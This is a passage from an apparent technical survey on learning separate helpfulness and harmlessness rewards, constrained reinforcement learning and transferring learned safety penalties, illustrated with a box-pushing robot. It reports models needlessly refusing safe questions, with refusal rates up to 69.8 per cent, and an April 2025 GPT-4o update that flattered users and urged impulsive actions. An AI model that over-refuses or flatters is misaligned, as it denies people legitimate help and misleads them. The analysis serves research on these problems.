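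Mixing reduced helpfulness less than it appears from these percentages. The helpful-only models averaged 51.3 per cent over the 17 helpfulness tasks, and the mixed models averaged 50.3 per cent. Most of the loss came from cases that only the harmless-only models had judged correctly. For example, on one set of deliberately misleading answers, the harmless-only models scored 74 per cent, the helpful-only models 23 per cent and the mixed models 21 per cent.

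Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that harmlessness training makes a model harder to mislead. A simpler explanation may be that the harmless-only models tend to reject whatever looks helpful, which gives the right result when the helpful-looking answer is the wrong choice. On an ordinary test of helpful answers, these models chose the better one 16 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

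Because nothing balanced the separate penalty, the harmless-only models also preferred refusing safe questions that deserved an answer. They preferred the answer only 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the networks. Nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness were also associated with harmlessness. These shared neurons made up less than 5 per cent of the total but strongly affected the scores. Copying their activity into a mixed model shifted its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpful-only or a harmless-only model. The two objectives seem to interfere with each other because they use the same parts of the network, at least in models this small.

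### Combining the labels before or after training

A designer with separate labels can still merge them before training. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024), or BFPO, combines helpfulness comparisons and safety labels into one overall ranking of answers. A simpler rule, called safe-first, compares two answers for helpfulness if both are safe and for harmlessness otherwise. For the box-pushing robot, this would mean comparing speed only when the box stays off the rugs in both clips.

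Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared these methods with one that keeps the objectives apart until training is over. They train four copies of a language model to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful, reversing the labels to get the two bad versions. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, φ_H, and the other two models give one for harmlessness, φ_S. The final model has the parameters

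θ = θ_base + η_H φ_H + η_S φ_S

Here θ_base stands for the starting model's parameters, and the two η values set the strength of each preference. A developer can change the η values in seconds without retraining, whereas safe-first fixes the priority before training begins.

The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The language model GPT-4o scored the answers, and higher scores are better. The last column shows how often each model refused harmless factual questions. Reward Soup also trains separate models and then merges them.

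| Method | When the objectives meet | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-first | Before training | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| BFPO | Before training | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| Safe RLHF | During training | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | After training | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors | After training | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

The methods that kept the objectives apart for longer scored higher on both measures but also refused more harmless questions. The training algorithm also affects needless refusals. Safe-first, BFPO and preference vectors use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a reward model. Safe RLHF and Reward Soup use reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors with reinforcement learning instead, needless refusals rose from 10.1 to 69.8 per cent.

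The fairest comparison is therefore between safe-first and preference vectors, which start from the same separate labels and use the same kind of training. Part of the difference comes from the reversed labels. Liang and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models to score a version of preference vectors without the unhelpful and harmful copies. It scored 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness, compared with 0.72 and −0.45 for safe-first and 2.00 and 3.25 for the full preference-vector method. The simpler version also scored higher than safe-first on both measures with the study's two other language models.

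This is some of the better evidence for keeping the objectives separate. But adding two full-strength changes may move a model further from its starting point than one round of training does, and that alone could raise both scores. Safe-first is also an imperfect substitute for single labels from people, because it applies one rule to every pair, while a person asked for an overall preference might accept a trivial harm for a much better answer.

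Human judges gave the preference-vector model a win rate of 78 per cent for helpfulness against the other methods' answers, compared with 32 per cent for Safe RLHF. For harmlessness, the win rates were 52 and 55 per cent. The test didn't include Safe-first.

### Checking that the model meets its limit

Safe RLHF tries to keep the average cost within its limit but offers no guarantee of success. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two safeguards. During training, they apply the limit to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost. They then test the finished model on prompts held back from training and reject it unless

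average cost + t × s / √m ≤ limit

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test answers, and t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence required. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5 and s is 2. At 90 per cent confidence, a model tested on 16 answers fails, because the left-hand side is about 0.17. With the same results from 100 answers it is about −0.24, and the model passes.

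The researchers gave their method and Safe RLHF the same reward and cost models, so their comparison tests the safeguards rather than the labels. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts from two versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. In a separate test with a smaller model, none of the models from 30 training runs broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the maximum the guarantee allows, the chance of no failures in 30 runs would be about 4 per cent. With much stricter limits of −9 and −12, Safe RLHF failed and the new method passed, but the researchers ran each only once.

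The guarantee covers only the learned cost, not harm itself. It also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. They trained their cost model only on comparisons of which answer was more harmful, and these can't determine whether zero is the right boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Adding 5 to every answer's cost, for example, would leave all the differences between answers unchanged. Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, which help the model learn where the boundary should lie.

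### Learning from yes-or-no answers

In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) set the boundary by asking people directly. Evaluators give a one-bit answer to each question. They say which of two behaviours is more helpful, which of the two is more harmless, and whether a single behaviour is harmless.

The method estimates gaps in helpfulness from the share of people giving each answer, without fitting a reward model or a cost model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a 73 per cent majority means a gap of about 1. The method estimates the distance from the safety limit in the same way, using answers to the single-behaviour question, and then uses that distance to adjust the weight on harmlessness.

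Liu and colleagues prove that their main algorithm's average shortfall in helpfulness and its average breach of the limit both shrink in proportion to

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

T is the number of updates, M is the number of evaluators who answer each question, H is the length of the behaviour they judge, and L depends on how sharply their answers respond to differences. More updates can't make up for too few evaluators, because the middle term depends only on M and L.

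The researchers tested the method with simulated evaluators on a problem with 10 states and four actions. Going from 16 to 64 evaluators per question helped the main algorithm, but going to 256 made almost no further difference. The obstacle is the number of answers this algorithm needs. It uses two comparison questions about each of the 40 combinations of state and action, plus one question about a single behaviour, so 64 evaluators give 5,184 answers in a single round of sampling. A second algorithm needs only 192 but learned much more slowly. The study proves that separate one-bit answers can be enough to enforce a limit, but the researchers did not compare them with single labels or try them on a language model.

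### Separate rewards for agents that act

An agent that moves objects is closer to the box-pushing robot than one that only writes text. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents with two teachers who had different preferences. In a moon-landing game, one teacher preferred precise landings and the other preferred to save fuel. In two running tasks, one preferred speed and the other a slow, energy-saving gait. In the last task, a robot arm closed a drawer, and one teacher judged its progress while the other judged its smoothness. Each pair contrasts the task with the way the agent does it, though none of these objectives is about damage.

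LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's comparisons. It then trains six policies that weight the teachers differently, so that people can choose among them. A simpler alternative pooled all the comparisons into one reward model, and its agents made almost no progress. Pooling can erase the signal. If one teacher prefers the faster of two clips and the other prefers the slower, the average label is 0.5, and the best-fitting reward is the same for both clips.

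However, an agent that averaged separate reward models also made almost no progress. Part of LEMUR's advantage came from its set of six policies, because the researchers scored each method by the best policy it offered each teacher. LEMUR could use a different policy for each teacher, while the simpler methods had to satisfy both teachers with one.

The existing method PbMORL is a better baseline because it also trains six policies but fits one model to the pooled comparisons. The researchers measured how much of the range of possible trade-offs each set of policies covered. LEMUR did clearly better on one running task (3.67 million compared with 2.27 million), but the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three tasks.

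The teachers in these experiments were programs. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and one of the resulting policies balanced speed and calm movement. Each researcher was told to judge one objective, so the trial didn't test whether one person can separate two kinds of complaint.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users of commercial chatbots often give feedback much like the box owner's bare disapproval. In ChatGPT, they can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used these marks as an additional reward in training an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. OpenAI writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but the mark doesn't show whether the answer was wrong, unsafe or merely unwelcome.

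The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that several changes, including the new reward, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

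OpenAI already used several rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shaped the result. Adding another reward to such a sum can reverse a choice even if the other rewards stay the same, and a small change in weights can determine whether it does. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 3 points lower on the reward from thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.2, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

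Separate safety tests didn't catch the problem before release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small user trial looked favourable, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured the same preference that had been used in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

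## Whether the learned penalty still works on a new task

Most of the agents described so far performed the same task in testing as in training. Hugessen and colleagues' argument for combining the penalty with the reward also concerned a fixed task. A designer who keeps the penalty separate from the reward may hope to reuse it later, when the furniture or the task has changed.

Suppose a new bookcase lengthens route C from 16 steps to 20, and the owner still wants an expected penalty of at most 5 points per trip. In the old layout, a weight of 0.6 steps per penalty point best approximated that limit.

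| Route | Steps | Side-effect penalty | Score at the old weight of 0.6 | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 16 | No |
| B | 14 | 5 | 17 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |

A robot that keeps the old weight now takes A on every trip and does twice the damage allowed. A robot that keeps the penalties and the limit, and solves the problem again, takes B. Tossing a coin between A and C would average 15 steps, one more than B. Any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would also select B, but the robot needs the limit to find that range. Starting with a slightly cautious weight doesn't help. At 0.7, the robot always took C in the old layout and did no damage. In the new layout, A scores 17 and B scores 17.5, so the robot takes A and crosses the delicate rug every time.

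Both robots have correct penalties, stored separately from the task reward. The designer gave one a fixed weight on damage and the other a fixed limit. If the owner would accept only 0.6 extra steps to avoid a point of damage, A is the right choice in the new layout and the fixed weight works as intended. A robot that has learned only a total for each route can't make either calculation, because it can't tell how much of C's total came from the route's length.

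### Correcting the reward or keeping a constraint

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning about safety from an expert whose task reward is known. Inverse reward correction, which includes Hugessen and colleagues' simplified method, learns what to add to the reward to make the expert's behaviour optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning learns a cost function and keeps it as a constraint.

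The constraint method treats an action as forbidden if it would have earned more task reward than the expert's action and the expert still didn't take it. Avoiding an action that would have earned no more doesn't show whether that action is forbidden. An expert who always takes C in the old layout therefore shows that A and B, which are both faster, are forbidden, but not whether a 30-step route across a third rug is.

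This comparison makes the constraint harder to learn. Ignoring logarithmic terms, Yue and colleagues prove that the following numbers of samples are enough to reach accuracy ε:

correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

constraint: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, and σ grows when some action is only slightly better or worse for the task than the expert's. The constraint method's extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Both formulas are upper bounds, so the true gap may be smaller. In the experiments, the correction learned faster.

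### How a fixed correction loses its effect

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example that shows the risk of reusing a correction. The shortest path to a goal is worth 10 but passes through an unsafe state. The next shortest path is worth 9 and avoids that state, and the expert always takes it. A correction of −1.5 for the unsafe state explains the expert's choice, because it lowers the value of the shortest path to 8.5.

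In a new environment where the safe path is worth only 8, the corrected unsafe path still scores 8.5, so the agent takes it. An agent that had learned to treat the state as forbidden would take the safe path in both environments.

Yue and colleagues give a general condition for this failure. In the original environment, the correction leaves the expert's action worth more than the unsafe one by some margin. The correction fails if new rewards or transition probabilities raise the unsafe action's value, relative to every alternative, by more than the margins the correction created. In their numerical example, the safe move was worth 2.40 and the unsafe one 1.90. After they doubled the reward at the goal and made some moves less reliable, the safe move was worth 4.05 and the unsafe one 6.80.

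For a hard constraint, which allows no cost at all, they prove that the learned cost keeps the agent away from any action that is both forbidden and tempting in the two environments. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't cover forbidden actions that become tempting only in a new task. If the owner changes the delivery point and the third rug now lies on the fastest route, the old demonstrations won't protect it.

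A limit above zero, like the owner's 5 points, comes with no such guarantee. In another of their examples, the limit is 0.8, the true cost of an unsafe cell is 1 and the learned cost is 0.85. Both costs exceed the limit, so the error makes no difference at first. In the new environment, a move towards the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The true expected cost is 0.9, still too high, but the learned one is 0.765, so the agent goes ahead. (These figures leave out discounting, which scales them all equally.)

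Changing only the reward is less of a problem for a learned cost. In one grid with a limit above zero, the correction became unsafe when the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 1.6, while the learned cost was still safe at 2, the highest value tested.

### When a transferred constraint is also efficient

An agent could stay safe by refusing to do anything the expert hadn't done, but it might then do the new task badly. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how far the learned cost can be from explaining the best behaviour in the new environment:

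loss ≤ (2/η) × max{d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/ρ}

Here d is the error in the learned cost, and θ is an angle that measures how much the transition probabilities differ between the two environments. ε₁ is an upper bound on the loss from using the learned cost with the new reward but the old transition probabilities, and η and ρ are constants that depend on the problem. If only the reward changes, θ is zero and the first term disappears.

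The bound requires an entropy bonus, a minimum rate of visits to every permitted state, and a true constraint that is the same in both environments. Even then, it may be very loose, because ρ shrinks exponentially as 1/(1 − γ) grows. For a long task, ε₁ would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

The researchers tested both methods on four seven-by-seven grids. In the original grids, the agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the new ones, it moved at random 10 per cent of the time and the reward was 2, 7, 7 or 15. Agents using the old correction entered forbidden cells. Agents using the learned penalty stopped entering them as training went on, and their rewards approached the expert's.

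These tests put the correction at a disadvantage that a designer could easily remove. The goal was the only source of reward, so raising its value multiplied the whole task reward by a constant. Multiplying the correction by the same constant would have restored the original balance, leaving only the extra randomness. This would not work in the survey's example, where the value of only one path changed.

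Yue and colleagues also trained a simulated half-cheetah that had to stay out of one region. They then raised its reward by 10 per cent and added noise to its observations. The correction again failed to keep the robot safe, and the learned cost transferred better. They repeated each experiment only three times, but the half-cheetah result suggests that even a modest change can make the correction fail.

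### Many explanations for one demonstration

The comparison so far relies on knowing the task reward. Without it, we can't tell whether an expert who takes C is protecting the rugs or enjoys the longer walk. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so methods in this field generally assume that the reward is observable.

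Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of how a safety limit can hide how much better one action is than another. An agent chooses between two actions, one worth 2 points more than the other. With an entropy bonus and no limit, it would pick the better action 88 per cent of the time, but the limit caps this at 75 per cent. An observer who doesn't know about the limit concludes that the better action is worth only 1.1 points more, and would wrongly predict that the agent would still pick it 75 per cent of the time without the limit. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1 points. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward carries over to all other limits and to slightly different transition probabilities only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant.

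Even if the task reward is known, the penalty is still uncertain. In the old layout, an expert who takes C shows that crossing on A is worse than losing 6 steps and crossing on B is worse than losing 2. Penalties worth 6.5 and 2.5 steps fit this. But if C takes 20 steps, A and B each total only 16.5 with their penalties included, so the robot goes back to crossing the rugs. The expert might also have been avoiding something else, such as a narrow doorway that A and B share.

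According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a common remedy is to choose the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless restrictions, but it again leaves the third rug unprotected.

### Learning one rule from several tasks

If the owner carries a box through the doorway on the way to another room, going through the doorway can't be forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of evidence, with the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

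The method alternates between two steps. It trains one policy per task to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. It then chooses a new constraint that penalises those policies as much as possible compared with the experts. All the tasks share this constraint, so if any expert needed a behaviour, that counts against forbidding it.

Kim and colleagues warn that learning from one task can produce a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do, whether or not it was unsafe. This happens partly because training often keeps some randomness in the policy. The learner then visits places the expert never went, and the method can separate the learner's behavior from the expert's by forbidding all of those places.

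The proof that the true constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be reward-optimal and limited by the constraint, and none can be a mixture of the others. A 15-by-15 grid with one state per cell and four moves would need 900 experts.

A more practical result assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average across tasks, nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts'. The number of training tasks required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and the square of the task length. Because the result only covers the average, the robot could still do badly on a particular task.

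The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through, with a penalty of 1 per step. Experts demonstrated ten tasks with different goals. A constraint learned from a single task included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them didn't work either. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered approximately the right maze, and the robot matched the experts' safety and performance. Because the robot was tested on the same ten tasks the experts demonstrated, the result shows how variety removes false restrictions, but not how the robot would handle a new task.

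Some rules also depend on the order of events, as when a rug survives one crossing but not ten. *ILCL* (2025) learns these rules as logical formulas. In two of its tests, Kim and colleagues' method earned high rewards by breaking such rules. ILCL broke them least in every training environment. It also learned a rule in simulation that a real robot then applied to holes at new angles.

### Whether one penalty can serve several tasks

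Tasks that share a penalty may need different weights on it. Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1 on ordinary deliveries and by 2 on urgent ones. In the old layout, the best way to meet the limit of 5 on both kinds of delivery is to choose between A and C by coin toss. A penalised reward keeps A and C equally attractive only if A's extra penalty is exactly 6 on ordinary deliveries and 12 on urgent ones, so adding the same penalty to both rewards can't work.

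*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a shared penalty may not exist, even when all the task rewards are known. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each task its own multiplier.

Lindner and colleagues instead record which combinations of behaviour people have demonstrated safely. Suppose one safe trip never touches a rug and another spends four steps on the sturdier one. A robot could choose between these trips at random, so any average between zero and four steps on that rug is also safe, as long as harm is proportional to the features being measured. On a new task, the robot may do whatever earns the most reward while keeping its averages within the range such mixtures can produce. This method doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' rewards or the true limits on harm.

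The tests used 10-by-10 grids where the agent could visit certain cells only a limited number of times. The method stayed safe when the goals moved and when the randomness was removed from the agent's movements. A competing method that was given every demonstrator's reward and learned one shared penalty was unsafe throughout. Choosing the best demonstrated policy stayed safe with new goals but failed when the randomness was removed.

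In a driving simulator, the researchers learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection, then tested a car that had to go straight. Their method kept the car safe, while cars with a learned penalty usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and got too close to other vehicles. These violations were much more frequent on the new task, and the researchers think this was probably because the penalty was now the wrong size.

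Safety reduced performance here too. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards, and the car sometimes stopped before the intersection because the planner couldn't find an acceptable way across. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. In the new layout, for example, it could take B only if its safe demonstrations included enough time on the sturdier rug.

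Varied experience helps in learning ordinary rewards as well as constraints. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that an ordinary learned reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. Its method first cycles through the available environments, then chooses the ones that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Part of the advantage in the multi-task experiments may therefore come from learning from more situations, which would also help a single-channel learner.

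### When a constraint includes habits from the old task

Separate constraints don't always transfer well. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) moved learned constraints between two simulated robots and between two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal. The robot had to avoid hazards in both tasks. One robot, Car, has two driven wheels, and the other, Point, is simpler. The table shows the reward and then the true safety cost for Point.

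| Where the constraint came from | Point reaches a goal | Point pushes a box |
|---|---|---|
| Point reaching a goal | 13.9; 27.9 | 0.6; 54.5 |
| Car reaching a goal | 12.2; 41.0 | 0.9; 50.3 |
| Point pushing a box | 0.5; 4.5 | 0.6; 26.2 |
| Car pushing a box | 0.1; 13.9 | 0.5; 25.7 |

In this table, the learned constraints transferred fairly well to a different robot doing the same task, although the reverse transfer, from Point to Car, reduced the reward for reaching a goal from 15.1 to 4.9. They transferred much worse to a different task. Constraints learned from pushing a box were so strict that Point earned hardly any reward for reaching a goal, and constraints learned from reaching a goal roughly doubled the safety cost of pushing a box.

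The method builds its constraint from what the expert normally does, and its features include speed and acceleration as well as distance from hazards. The constraint may therefore include habits that suit box-pushing but aren't safety rules. Box-pushing was also difficult even for an agent that knew the true constraint, so the demonstrations were poor. In either case, the constraint still contained information about the old task, even though it was stored separately.

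### From demonstrations to approval

These results come from demonstrations, so applying them to approval signals requires an inference. In the closest direct test, Chirra and colleagues report that a cost function learned from "safe" and "unsafe" labels could train an agent with a different body or different dynamics from scratch, without new feedback. The agent changed but the task did not, and the labels covered only safety. To test the rug problem, researchers could collect ordinary approvals in one house, with and without reason labels, then change the route or the delivery point and compare the robots trained on each set. Nobody seems to have run this experiment yet.

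The arithmetic of weights and limits should carry over, since it doesn't depend on how the robot learned its penalties. Approval could even have an advantage over demonstrations. Crossing the third rug leads nowhere useful, so the robot learns nothing from seeing an expert avoid it, but an owner can still reject the move if the robot proposes it.

Varying the task might also help to interpret unlabelled disapproval. Pushing the box to the right across a rug makes good progress if the goal is on the right, but poor progress if it is on the left. If the owner objects in both cases, the rug is the more likely reason. By changing the goal, the designer can collect all four combinations of progress and surface that the robot needed in the first section, even if the robot always does its job well.

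Strict approval makes transfer harder because it gives both rugs the same penalty of 10, and a limit is useful only if the penalties have the right scale. Route B then appears to break the limit of 5 as badly as route A does, so a robot that always takes the same route would walk the full 20 steps of route C.

People may also judge an action against the alternatives, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with the dog. In the old layout, an owner who counts a point of damage as one extra step disapproves when a robot switches from its usual route, C, to B. In the new layout, steps and damage add up to 19 for B and 20 for both A and C, so B is the best route. A robot that stored the earlier disapproval as a fact about the rug would still avoid the rug. Asking what an action damages, instead of whether it is acceptable, might reduce this problem.

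### Penalties that depend on the task

Perhaps the penalty shouldn't transfer at all, because changing the task can change what counts as a side effect. If the robot's next job is to clean the rug, it has to cross the rug. With a penalty of 10 per crossing and a limit of 5, it couldn't complete even one crossing.

Driving has less extreme examples. Cars merging onto a highway can safely leave smaller gaps in slow, heavy traffic than at high speed in bad weather, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Social norms also affect how fast people drive and how much room they leave, according to the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues. The guarantees for transferred and shared constraints assume that the true constraint stays the same, so they don't cover such changes.

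A designer could make the task an input to the penalty function. The robot would then need some feedback about the rug on each new kind of task, which loses part of the benefit of reusing the penalty. The designer could instead penalize the harmful effect, scratching the rug, rather than being on the rug, because only the first penalty can apply to both delivery and cleaning.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' features record whether the robot is pushing a box, so the learned penalty need not apply to a robot that crosses the same rug without one. But the penalty would not cover damage from the cleaning, such as bleach on the fibres, until someone objected. A reason in the owner's own words could help settle what carries over, because "the box scratches it" leaves the robot free to clean and "keep off the rug" does not.
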